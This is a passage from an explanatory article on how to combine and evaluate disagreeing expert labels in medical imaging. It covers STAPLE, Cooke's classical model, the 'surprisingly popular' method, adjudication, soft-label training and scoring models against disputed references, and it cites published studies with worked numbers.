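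Suppose half the pixels in an area belong to a tumour. Two generous experts each mark 95% of the tumour pixels and 20% of the others. A cautious expert marks 70% of the tumour pixels and 2% of the others. If the two generous experts mark a pixel and the cautious one does not, the probability that it belongs to the tumour is about 87%, before any smoothing.

The final outline depends on the cut-off developers choose. A cut-off of 50% would include this pixel, but one of 95% would exclude it. *Large scale crowdsourced radiotherapy segmentations across a variety of cancer anatomic sites* used a cut-off of 95% to build separate consensus outlines for experts and non-experts.

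Including more background in the image can also change how much weight each expert's outline gets, because nobody marks the extra pixels and so every expert's specificity rises. However, *Improved Estimation of Cardiac Function Parameters*, which used STAPLE to combine outlines of the heart's left ventricle, reports that its results did not depend on the size of the background.

STAPLE works poorly with few experts. *Analyzing inter-reader variability affecting deep ensemble learning for COVID-19 detection* used it to combine the markings of two radiologists. When there are only two experts and they disagree about a region, their answers give little indication of who is right. *Standardised lesion segmentation for imaging biomarker quantitation*, a set of recommendations from European radiology and cancer-research organisations, advises combining as many manual outlines as possible.

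### Allowing for hard cases

Dawid and Skene's method gives an expert the same error rates on a faint shadow as on an obvious pneumonia. Item response models, which psychologists developed to analyse exams, also estimate how hard each case is. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds three properties for each case: its difficulty, how sharply it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easily someone can get it right by guessing.

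Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) used a simpler model to build *CleanPatrick*, a collection for testing software that finds faults in image datasets. They started with 16,577 photographs of skin conditions whose diagnoses came from captions in online atlases. They collected 496,377 yes-or-no votes from 933 people on a medical labelling platform. The three tasks were to say whether a photograph's diagnosis was "clearly wrong", to find near-duplicates, and to find photographs that did not belong in the collection.

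The model gives each person an ability c and each photograph a value b. The sign of b gives the right answer, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and its size shows how easy the question is. Then:

chance of a "yes" vote = 1 / (1 + e^(−cb))

When the right answer is "yes", for example, the chance of a correct vote might be:

| | Easy photograph (b = 1.5) | Hard photograph (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
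| Skilled person (c = 2) | 95% | 60% |
| Less skilled person (c = 0.5) | 68% | 52% |

Under this model, a wrong vote on a hard photograph is weaker evidence of low ability than a wrong vote on an easy one. Someone with a negative ability is wrong more often than right, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the opposite label.

The formula cannot represent photographs that mislead skilled people. It gives anyone with positive ability a better than even chance of being right on every photograph, and greater ability always raises that chance. If most skilled people make the same mistake, the model will probably give b the wrong sign and treat their answer as correct.

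To check the results, Gröger and colleagues asked three dermatologists to review 400 examples for each task. The dermatologists agreed closely about near-duplicates (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91) but much less about wrong diagnoses (0.42). Their majority answer matched the crowd's on 96% of the near-duplicate examples and 67% of the wrong-diagnosis ones.

The model's estimated error rate for its answers about wrong diagnoses was only 8.4%. This can't be compared directly with the 33% disagreement, because the researchers deliberately included many uncertain cases among the 400. Still, the dermatologists' low agreement makes their majority answer a weak test of the crowd's. The researchers also used the dermatologists' answers to set the final cut-off, which counted a diagnosis as wrong only if the model gave at least a 77% probability that it was wrong.

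### Weighting votes by confidence

Experts can say how sure they are about each case, which may help when one of them recognises something that the others missed. If experts' errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a vote is its log-odds:

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the chance that the expert is right. An expert who is guessing gets a weight of 0, and the weight rises steeply as p approaches 1.

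Suppose one expert answers "cancer" with 95% confidence, and two answer "no cancer" with 70% confidence each. The first expert's answer has a weight of 2.94. The other two have weights of about 0.85 each, which total 1.69, so the combined label is "cancer", with a probability of 78%.

But if the first expert is right on only 75% of the answers given with 95% confidence, the correct weight is 1.10. If the two dissenters are well calibrated, their combined weight is still 1.69, so the label becomes "no cancer" and the probability of cancer is 36%. A single overconfident expert can therefore overrule two well-calibrated ones.

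Such overconfidence is common enough to matter, since doctors' confidence often does not match their accuracy. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies in which experts gave ranges for uncertain quantities. Fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate, meaning that the true values fell within their ranges about as often as they should have.

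Developers can correct an expert's confidence by checking the expert's past answers. If an expert was right on 15 of 20 answers given with 95% confidence, developers can treat the next such answer as 75% likely to be right. Twenty answers are too few for a precise correction, though. The expert's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, and the expert should outweigh the two dissenters if it is above 84%. Combining the records of many experts gives a steadier estimate but hides differences between them.

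Adding up even perfectly corrected weights assumes that the experts make errors independently. If the two dissenters always make the same mistakes, the second vote adds no information and their combined weight should be 0.85. The first expert's answer, with a corrected weight of 1.10, then wins after all.

### Weighting experts by their performance

Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their field, not by how confident they say they are in general. Cooke designed it for uncertain quantities, such as how many people a contaminated food will make ill. For each quantity, experts give a middle estimate and a range that they think has a 90% chance of containing the true value. The test questions are the ones whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

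The weight is the product of two scores. The first, statistical accuracy, measures how plausible an expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were right. If an expert's 90% ranges miss the true value on two questions out of ten, that could easily be bad luck, since a perfectly calibrated expert has a 26% chance of missing at least two. The chance of missing at least seven is only about 1 in 110,000. The second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges.

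Accuracy affects an expert's weight much more than informativeness does, according to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study that used the method. Experts therefore cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges. Those whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

The method then averages the experts' full probability distributions, not the ends of their ranges. If one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends gives 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. Averaging the distributions keeps both possibilities. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, found that this improves accuracy even when all experts have equal weight. Across 570 predictions, the average of the experts' middle estimates was typically 1.46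 times as far from the truth as the middle of their averaged distributions.

Performance weights do well when tested on the same questions used to set them, but this is an easy test. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights on about 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, compared with 32 of 33 on the easier test. Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42.

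The performance-weighted combinations were slightly less statistically accurate than the equal-weighted ones, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but they gave narrower, more informative ranges. Their overall scores were higher because the overall score multiplies accuracy by informativeness, the same two qualities that determine the weights. The advantage was largest in studies where the best expert was very good.

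Cooke co-wrote both analyses, and earlier tests had mixed results. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, a result that could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng later published two analyses that reached different conclusions about whether the advantage was statistically significant. Colson and Cooke argue that these tests, which left out one question at a time, were biased against performance weights.

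Developers could apply the same principle to medical images by testing experts on cases with biopsy results. But the evidence for the method comes mostly from estimates of quantities in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology, and it is "fairly demanding" to carry out, according to Hanea and Nane in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Sometimes a minority knows something that the majority does not. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes because they knew that it is a large city in the state. Those who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the answers by confidence would not correct the majority's error, because both groups were about equally sure.

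Prelec and colleagues ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than predicted. For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, people who wrongly say "yes" expect almost everyone to agree, while people who know it isn't expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for "yes" is therefore higher than the actual vote, so the method chooses "no".

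The researchers also show why votes and confidence may not be enough, even if everyone reasons perfectly. They construct two questions on which two-thirds of people say yes with 67% confidence and the rest say no with 83% confidence. On the first question, 95% would have said yes if "yes" were true, so a two-thirds vote points to "no". On the second, 17% would have said yes if "no" were true, so the same vote points to "yes". Asking people to predict others' answers can distinguish the two cases.

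The first situation could arise when dermatologists judge a skin lesion. Suppose a harmless scar looks so much like a tumour that 60% of dermatologists call it cancer, whereas 90% would if it really were cancer. If the dermatologists know these rates, they will predict that between 60% and 90% will say "cancer". The vote of 60% will be lower than the average prediction, which shows that the lesion is harmless.

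In a test of the method, 25 dermatologists judged photographs of 80 skin lesions as benign or malignant and predicted how their colleagues' opinions would divide. All the lesions had been biopsied. The surprisingly popular answers agreed better with the biopsy results, as measured by kappa, than majority or confidence-weighted votes did. The advantage was hard to measure precisely with so few lesions. In the researchers' simulations of studies with 50 questions and 30 people, the advantage over majority voting was statistically significant only 40% of the time.

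The paper reports larger error reductions when it pools the lesions with questions about state capitals, general knowledge and artwork prices. Across all the questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge.

The art experiment shows how voting can fail when the correct answer is rare. For an artwork worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority recognised this only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for every person. Radiologists voting on a rare disease could make a similar mistake.

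Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, which needs answers to many questions, the surprisingly popular method can work on a single one. But it depends on some experts having better evidence than others, and on the group having a reasonable idea of how its members will answer. If the available evidence misleads everyone, the surprisingly popular answer can be wrong.

### Settling disagreements by discussion

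In adjudication, experts discuss the cases they disagree on, or another expert decides. Discussion lets one expert point out something the others overlooked. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured the effect of adjudication on diagnoses of diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the back of the eye.

Three retina specialists separately graded photographs of patients' eyes on a five-point scale, from no retinopathy to the most severe form. They then reviewed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly in writing and partly in live sessions, until they reached a consensus. The test set had 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade.

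Individual specialists had identified 74–82% of the cases that the final consensus graded as moderate or worse. Their majority vote had identified 88.1% (185 of 210). The other 25 cases were identified only through discussion, and the majority had graded 22 of them as having no retinopathy. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 photographs, 97 of them to a more severe grade.

Some of the changes corrected errors that more votes might not have fixed. Dust or marks on the camera lens can look like microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels), and the same marks appeared in many photographs. The specialists also found that the official definitions did not clearly separate some grades, such as moderate and severe, so they agreed on more precise ones, which resolved many of their disagreements.

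The specialists said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice, so the consensus is partly a new standard rather than a more accurate reading under the old one. No independent test confirmed the consensus. The specialists also discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so they could not correct a mistake that all three had made.

Krause and colleagues then trained a model on more than 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades and used 3,737 photographs with adjudicated grades to choose settings such as image resolution. Measured against the specialists' consensus, the model had an AUC of 0.986 for moderate or worse disease, compared with 0.942 for an earlier model.

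This gain does not show how much adjudication helped, because the new model also had more training data, sharper images and a different design, and the researchers did not tune an otherwise identical model with majority grades. Adjudicated grades did make the benefit of sharper images easier to see for mild or worse disease. They raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 measured against the consensus, but by only about 1% against the majority grades. But for moderate or worse disease, sharper images alone produced a larger gain against the majority grades (0.026) than against the consensus (0.018).

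Discussion takes a lot of expert time because it occupies several experts at once. Suppose three specialists each spend a minute on each of 1,000 images, which takes 50 hours in total. If they disagree on 150 images and discuss each for four minutes, that adds 30 hours. Asking two more specialists to grade the disputed images separately would add only 5 hours. Extra votes are a better use of time if most disagreements come from random slips, while discussion is more useful if experts are misreading the same features or using different definitions.

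Talking can also make a group less accurate. Scientific American's *Hive Mind* reports that some researchers have found this, presumably because people's errors are no longer independent once they communicate. Suppose three experts are each right 80% of the time. A majority vote of their independent answers is right 89.6% of the time. If the two junior experts always defer to the senior one, the group is right only 80% of the time, but its unanimous answers make the labels look more reliable. The same can happen when the group defers to its most confident member.

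Deference is hard to detect from the final labels. In Krause and colleagues' study, the consensus matched one specialist's original grades more closely than the other two's, with a weighted kappa of 0.91 compared with 0.82 and 0.80. That specialist may have been the most accurate or the most persuasive. Follow-up examinations or more detailed scans of the same eyes could help determine which.

Developers can reduce deference among experts by collecting independent grades first, as Krause and colleagues did, and by having the experts exchange anonymous written reasons before they meet. They should also keep the original answers so they can check whose opinion usually prevails and train models on the disagreement.

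## When should a model be trained on the disagreement itself?

If six of ten radiologists see pneumonia on one X-ray and all ten see it on another, a majority vote labels both images "pneumonia". A model trained on these labels cannot learn that the first image was harder to judge. Gitau objects to majority voting for this reason, since it gives a borderline bone-marrow cell a definite answer. A single definite answer is called a hard label. A soft label instead gives each possible answer a probability, such as 60% "pneumonia" and 40% "clear" for the first X-ray.

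### Training on vote shares

Cross-entropy training works with either kind of label. If q is the share of experts who say "pneumonia" and p is the model's predicted probability, then:

loss = −q × log(p) − (1 − q) × log(1 − p)

For the image with six positive votes out of ten, the loss depends on the label as follows:

| Model's prediction | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
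| Loss with the soft label (q = 0.6) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.85 |
| Loss with the hard label (q = 1) | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With a hard label, the loss always falls as the model becomes more confident in that label. With a soft label, the slope of the loss is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability and q is the experts' vote share. The slope is zero only when p equals q, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the vote share.

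Training on one randomly chosen expert's answer per image leads, on average, to the same prediction as training on all the experts' answers, but it takes more images. Training on majority labels leads to a different prediction. If each expert has a 60% chance of calling a certain type of image positive, a majority of eleven experts will do so about 75% of the time, so the model learns to predict 75% instead of 60%.

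A vote share is the fraction of experts who report a disease, which can differ from the probability that the patient has it. Ten experts can all miss a tumour, and a model trained on their votes will learn to give similar tumours a probability near zero. Vote shares also depend on how likely a disease must seem before experts report it. If ten radiologists all think pneumonia is 40% likely, and all report it when they think it is more than 30% likely, the vote share is 100%. To turn vote shares into probabilities of disease, developers need outcomes such as biopsy results.

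Soft labels often seem to improve accuracy, but some of the gain may come from collecting more answers per image, which also corrects wrong labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*. They collected about six new answers for each image in two sets of digits, one handwritten and one made by blending pairs of digits. They then trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels and the new soft labels.

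On handwritten digits that people disagreed about, the new majority labels changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points, and soft labels added another 0.9 to 4.9 points. On disputed blended digits, the new majority labels added 0.7 to 4.4 points and soft labels another 4.4 to 6.3. The models' probabilities improved more clearly than their accuracy. For the most capable network on disputed handwritten digits, cross-entropy exceeded its lowest possible value by 1.66 with majority labels and by 0.67 with soft labels. Pavlovic and colleagues warn against assuming that medical images would give similar results.

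*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues, 2025) suggests that soft labels can help in medicine when experts disagree a lot. Three pathologists marked tissue features, such as poorly formed glands, on each of 1,015 images. Each feature belongs to one of three grades of cancer. The researchers trained models to find the features and tested how well the results matched the pathologists' majority view of the grades. Models trained with cross-entropy loss had an average Dice score across the grades of 0.625 with soft labels and 0.168 with majority labels.

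Majority voting had forced the researchers to exclude 13.6% of the tissue pixels from training because no feature won a majority on them, and rare features seldom won a vote. Soft labels had little advantage when the researchers trained models directly on the three grades, on which the pathologists agreed much more. Even with soft labels, the final model never ranked comedonecrosis, one of the rarest features and a sign of dangerous cancer, as the most likely feature.

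A vote share is also a coarse estimate when only a few experts answer each case. With three experts, it can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, whatever the true split among experts in general. In *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), which studied subjective judgments about text, soft labels from a few annotators improved calibration only slightly.

### Asking each expert for probabilities

Even a large vote can hide uncertainty, because experts who are each only 51% sure that a picture shows a truck will all vote "truck". In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) therefore asked 248 online workers to give probabilities when they labelled 1,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, most chosen because earlier workers had disagreed on the label. Each worker gave the most likely label and its probability, could do the same for a second label, and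 ticked any labels they considered definitely wrong.

Models trained on the averaged probabilities of about six workers per picture did about as well as models trained on the votes of about 51 workers. But giving probabilities took each worker about 32 seconds per picture, compared with 1.8 seconds for a vote, so six sets of probabilities took about 192 seconds and 51 votes took about 92. Collecting probabilities is most useful when experts are hard to find, because it requires fewer people but more total time.

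Asking workers only for the two most likely labels, without probabilities, may capture most of the benefit. Collins and colleagues also trained models as if each worker had answered this way, and they estimate that collecting these answers would take about 77 seconds for six workers. Cross-entropy on the earlier workers' votes was 1.30, compared with 1.28 for the full method, a difference well within the margin of error.

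Probabilities take less work to provide when there are only two possible answers, because the expert adds only one number. The University of Pittsburgh's *Cost-effective labeling of data* describes this extra effort as typically small compared with making the original judgment, since the expert has already studied the case.

However, doctors' stated confidence is often wrong, and the model learns those errors. If a doctor says "50%" whenever the true chance of disease is 30%, a model trained on those answers with a 50% cutoff will call an image positive once the true chance exceeds 30%. It may still rank patients correctly, as with one-sided label errors.

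*Learning with Confidence* (De Vries and Thierens, 2024) used simulated experts on 17 public datasets to test four kinds of miscalibration: probabilities that were too high, too low, too extreme or too close to 50%. At the strongest setting, an expert whose probabilities were too high would typically say 80% when the truth was 50%. The best soft-label methods still ranked cases better than hard-label methods under all four kinds. Random errors in the probabilities did more harm. When these errors were large, hard labels did as well or slightly better on datasets with little uncertainty to begin with.

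Another test used real data from 717 urine cultures. Medical experts had judged whether each patient had an infection and rated their own confidence. Soft-label methods predicted the experts' yes-or-no answers about as well as hard-label methods did, and their probabilities were closer to the experts' stated confidence. The dataset had no independent diagnoses, so the test does not show whether that confidence was justified.

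### A separate output for each expert

Averaging answers discards information about who gave them. Suppose one doctor reports even faint signs of disease and another reports only clear ones. If they grade different images, a model that isn't told who graded which will be trained on contradictory labels for similar images. It could instead learn to predict each doctor's answer separately.

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, tried this with diabetic retinopathy. At least one of 54 eye doctors had graded each of their 126,522 training photographs on a five-point scale. Their network analysed every photograph in the same way up to its last layer, which had a separate output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one more for all the others combined.

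The researchers then learned how much weight to give each output. For every training image, they combined the outputs for doctors who had not graded it and adjusted the weights to match the grades from those who had. They tested the result on 3,547 photographs whose grades three specialists had settled by discussion:

| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| One output, trained on the doctors' average grades | 23.8% |
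| One output, trained on labels that allow for each doctor's estimated reliability | 23.7% |
| 31 outputs, averaged equally | 21.9% |
| 31 outputs, with learned weights | 20.6% |

Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help further. Image models have improved a lot since 2017, so the differences between these methods are more informative than the error rates. The approach needs many labels from each doctor. It also cannot correct a mistake that nearly all of them make, because the weights depend on how well the outputs predict other doctors' grades.

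### Ranges of outlines and levels of agreement

When experts draw outlines, vote shares also lose the information about which pixels each expert included together. Suppose two of four radiologists include a shadow beside a tumour and two leave it out. Every pixel in the shadow gets a vote share of 50%. The shares would be the same if two radiologists had included only the left half of the shadow and the other two only the right half, even though all four outlines would be different from the original ones.

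The probabilistic U-Net, which Simon Kohl and colleagues published in 2018, addresses this by producing many complete outlines for one image. It combines the image with a set of random numbers, and each new set gives another plausible outline. In the example, a well-trained model would include the whole shadow in about half of its outlines and leave it out of the rest. A doctor planning radiotherapy could then see the realistic alternatives.

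Riera-Marín, García López and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rater Calibrated Segmentation Models*, still treat each pixel separately, but they train the model to predict how many readers marked it. The answers have a natural order, so a prediction of three readers is a smaller mistake than a prediction of none if the truth is two. Cross-entropy does not take this order into account. The researchers add a loss called the ranked probability score:

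loss = average over j of (actual chance that at most j readers marked the pixel − predicted chance)²

With three readers, j runs from 0 to 3. If two readers marked the pixel, confidently predicting that all three did gives a loss of 1/4, and confidently predicting that none did gives a loss of 2/4.

They tested the method on four tasks. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the models' probabilities and the share of readers who marked the pixels:

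| Task | Readers | Hard label (median reader) | Vote share | One random reader at a time | Number of readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer in colon tissue | 7 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Optic disc in the eye | 7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Optic cup in the eye | 7 | 13.3 | 20.4 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| Lung damage after COVID-19 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 1.5 |

The new method had the smallest gap on every task and separated marked from unmarked pixels about as well as the others. Surprisingly, training on vote shares was worse than using a hard label on three of the four tasks. In theory, training with cross-entropy on vote shares leads to the same predictions as training on one random reader at a time. The large difference between those two columns therefore suggests that training details affected the results, and that vote shares might do better in another setup.

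The new method's final probability also differs from what the test measures, which is the share of readers who marked the pixel. The method gives the chance that at least half of them did. If the model is certain that five of seven readers marked the pixel, this probability is 100%, although the share is 71%. Using the predicted average share instead would remove the mismatch.

### Predicting which cases experts will dispute

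A hospital could also use a model of disagreement to decide which patients need a second opinion. *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2018) trained models to predict which retinal photographs doctors would grade differently. Most photographs had only one to three grades. On more than 20% of them, the doctors disagreed about whether the patient needed to see a specialist.

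The researchers measured disagreement as the chance that two randomly drawn grades differ, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared vote shares. A six-to-four split gives 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48, and a unanimous vote gives 0. They compared two models for predicting whether this number would be high. One predicted the vote shares, from which they calculated the disagreement, and the other predicted the disagreement directly.

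Training a model directly on disagreement has an advantage when doctors have information that the model doesn't. Suppose two patients have identical photographs but different medical histories. Every doctor diagnoses the first patient with the disease and every doctor clears the second. A model that is given only the photographs and trained to predict the vote share will predict 50% for both, which implies a disagreement of 0.5. A model trained directly on disagreement will correctly predict 0.

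The best direct model had an AUC of 0.78, and the better of the two models that predicted vote shares had an AUC of 0.77. AUC is the chance that a disputed photograph gets a higher score than an undisputed one, so random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect model would reach 1.

An AUC of 0.78 is useful but far from perfect. Suppose a fifth of photographs are disputed, and the scores of disputed and undisputed photographs each follow a bell curve of the same width. If a hospital sent the highest-scoring fifth for a second opinion, it would catch about 48% of the disputed photographs, compared with 20% if it chose at random.

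Raghu and colleagues also tested the models on photographs that had grades from many specialists and a final grade settled by discussion. The best model predicted whether the majority grade would differ from the final one with an AUC of 0.81, against 0.79 for the best vote-share model. This is encouraging because a second opinion is most useful when the first is wrong. But the models may miss photographs on which nearly every doctor makes the same mistake, because they learned from disagreement. The approach may also not work for other kinds of expert judgment. An attempt to predict when physicians would disagree about chatbot answers largely failed.

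### Which disagreement to keep

Disagreement is worth keeping when it comes from an ambiguous image or from defensible differences in where experts set their thresholds. Slips and lack of skill are different, because a model that reproduces them will give doubtful answers about clear images. A single round of votes cannot separate these causes, but a second round can help. Suppose eight of ten readers call an image positive, and all ten unknowingly see it again months later:

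| Cause of the split | Likely result of the second reading |
|---|---|
| Different thresholds | The same two readers dissent |
| Ambiguous image | About two readers dissent, but often not the same two |
| Slips | Most or all of the dissent disappears |

When two readers label the same images a second time, most of their slips disappear, because slips are rare on any one image and so are unlikely to be repeated. Developers can average the two rounds of labels to remove much of this noise while keeping the other kinds of disagreement.

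In the retinopathy data that Guan and colleagues used, two doctors gave the same grade 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same image twice repeated the grade 70.7% of the time. Doctors contradicted themselves about two-thirds as often as they did one another (29.3% against 44.6%), so much of the disagreement would have arisen even if one doctor had given all the grades. If these self-contradictions are concentrated on a few images, those images are probably ambiguous, but if they are spread evenly, slips are a more likely cause.

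A reader who lacks skill may repeat the same mistakes, so a second reading can make poor skill look like a different threshold. Later outcomes can distinguish the two. Suppose three readers each examine 100 patients with cancer and 100 without:

| Reader | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 |
| B | 75 | 8 |
| C | 75 | 20 |

Reader B finds fewer cancers than reader A but raises fewer false alarms, so both may be using reasonable thresholds. Reader C misses as many cancers as B and raises as many false alarms as A, which suggests lower skill. Developers could give C's answers less weight in a soft label. They could keep separate outputs for A and B, because averaging the two would produce a threshold that neither uses.

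Outcomes can also show whether dissent helps predict disease. If biopsies find cancer in 97% of the lesions that experts unanimously called cancer and 70% of those they called cancer by eight votes to two, the dissent is a useful warning. If the rate is 97% for both groups, the dissent was probably noise, and a model trained to reproduce it would be less certain than it should be.

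## How can a model be tested when the experts who set the answers disagree?

Developers usually test a model by counting how often it matches experts' labels. When the experts disagree, no model can match all of them, so a score of 85% may be poor on one set of images while 80% is excellent on another.

### The agreement ceiling

Suppose experts answer a yes-or-no question about each image in a test set. They are unanimous on 70% of the images, split 80 to 20 on another 20%, and split 60 to 40 on the last 10%. A model that doesn't know which expert it will face can do no better than give the more popular answer every time. It then matches a randomly chosen expert on

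0.7 × 100% + 0.2 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 92%

of the images. This is the ceiling for every model, however well it recognises disease.

Experts match one another less often than this. Two randomly chosen experts agree on 68% of the images with an 80–20 split (0.8² + 0.2²) and 52% of those with a 60–40 split, so they agree on 89% of images overall. A model that always gives the popular answer therefore scores 3 points higher than the average expert, even if it has no information that the experts lack.

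Whether a model scores above or below the average expert depends on how much the experts disagree. Compare a model's scores on two test sets:

| | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous / 80–20 / 60–40 images | 70% / 20% / 10% | 40% / 30% / 30% |
| Ceiling | 92% | 82% |
| Agreement between two experts | 89% | 76% |
| Model's score | 85% | 80% |

The model scores higher on the first set, but there it scores below the average expert and 7 points below the ceiling. On the second set, it scores above the average expert and only 2 points below the ceiling.

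Using a majority vote as the reference raises the highest score a model can reach, but a small panel's verdict still depends partly on chance. If 60% of all experts would call an image positive, a panel of five will vote "positive" only 68% of the time. On such images, a model that always predicts the answer most experts would give matches the panel 68% of the time, and another expert matches it 54% of the time.

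A fair comparison between a model and an expert also leaves the expert's own answer out of the reference. If three experts answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, each matches the majority of the three 75% of the time, while an outsider matches it 50% of the time. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) avoids this bias with a leave-one-out comparison, which sets one dermatologist's answers aside when forming the reference. This required knowing what each of three dermatologists had answered, which the researchers could reconstruct for only 78 of 318 suitable cases. The dermatologists were less confident about these 78 than about the other 240, so the test probably covers unusually hard cases.

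### Scoring by level of agreement

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, treat an expert's answer as the toss of a weighted coin. If three of five reference readers chose the majority label, they assume that another expert has a 60% chance of choosing it. The expert's expected accuracy on a test set is then the average share of readers who chose the majority label. On a test set of 100 images, an expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more if agreement on each image is 60%, and a 99% chance if it is 90%.

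They recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement, and tried this on the CheXpert test set. Five radiologists had each labelled its 500 chest X-rays to set the reference, and three others had read the same images for comparison. The table shows accuracy at spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, for the three extra radiologists and Gemini 3, a Google model that newer ones have since replaced:

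| Reference radiologists who agreed | Images | Expected accuracy | Three extra radiologists | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 50 | 60% | 67% | 62% |
| 4 of 5 | 105 | 80% | 90% | 77% |
| 5 of 5 | 345 | 97% | 98% | 72% |
| All images | 500 | 90% | 93% | 72% |

The radiologists led the model by 26 points on the unanimous images but only 5 points on the most disputed ones. A test set of mostly disputed images would have made the model look almost as good as a radiologist. Disputed images also made comparisons between models misleading. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on them, but Gemini 3 was ahead on unanimous images.

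The evidence is weaker for rare findings. For an enlarged heart, the researchers highlight F1, which combines the share of positive images a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are right. Gemini 3 scored 0.66 overall against the radiologists' 0.68, but 0.35 against their 0.70 on unanimous images. Only about six of the 162 unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so a few answers could account for much of the gap. F1 also falls when a finding is rare. With 90% agreement, an expert's expected F1 is 0.90 if half the images are positive and 0.15 if 1% are.

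Elangovan and colleagues count an adjudicator's decision as one more opinion. If two doctors disagree and a third decides, two of the three doctors support the label, and a different third doctor might have reversed it. A test set with adjudicated labels can therefore contain many disputed cases even though each has a single final answer.

Scoring by agreement can miss a model's errors. Images that experts label unanimously tend to be easy, so a model that does well on them may still fail on the borderline cases where doctors most want help. Experts may also agree on a label that is wrong.

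### Scoring against vote shares

Developers can keep disputed images in the test by scoring the model against vote shares instead of majority labels. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, do this with a "soft" version of AUC, the chance that a model gives a positive image a higher score than a negative one. An image that 60% of experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative:

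soft AUC = sum of (positive share of the higher-ranked image × negative share of the lower-ranked one) / (total positive shares × total negative shares)

The sum covers every pair of images. Suppose all experts call image A positive, 60% call B positive and none call C positive. The positive shares total 1.6 and the negative shares 1.4. With majority labels, A and B are both positive, so a model gets a perfect AUC whether it ranks them A, B, C or B, A, C. The soft version separates the two rankings:

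| Ranking | Ordinary AUC | Soft AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1.00 | (0.4 + 1 + 0.6) / 2.24 = 0.89 |
| B, A, C | 1.00 | (0 + 0.6 + 1) / 2.24 = 0.71 |

The best possible soft AUC here is 0.89, because B counts as partly positive and partly negative, and no ranking can place its positive part above its negative part. Soft scores therefore tend to be lower than ordinary ones, so comparing the two directly would be misleading.

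Lionetti and colleagues compared four image networks on nine tasks, three from each of three collections, one of skin lesions and two of chest X-rays. The R² between ordinary and soft AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.98 across tasks. Switching to soft AUC changed which network ranked best on several tasks, often in favour of VGG-16, an old design. On CleanPatrick, a collection for testing software that finds faults in datasets, one method for finding wrong diagnoses dropped from second place to near the bottom.

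Four networks are too few for a precise R², and students rather than doctors had rated the skin lesions. However, rankings also changed when the researchers fully retrained the networks on CheXpert and when they compared models from its public leaderboard. When they repeatedly resampled the experts' answers, soft scores gave more consistent rankings than ordinary scores did. The study had no patient outcomes to check the rankings against, so this consistency doesn't prove that the soft rankings are better.

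### Calibration with several readers

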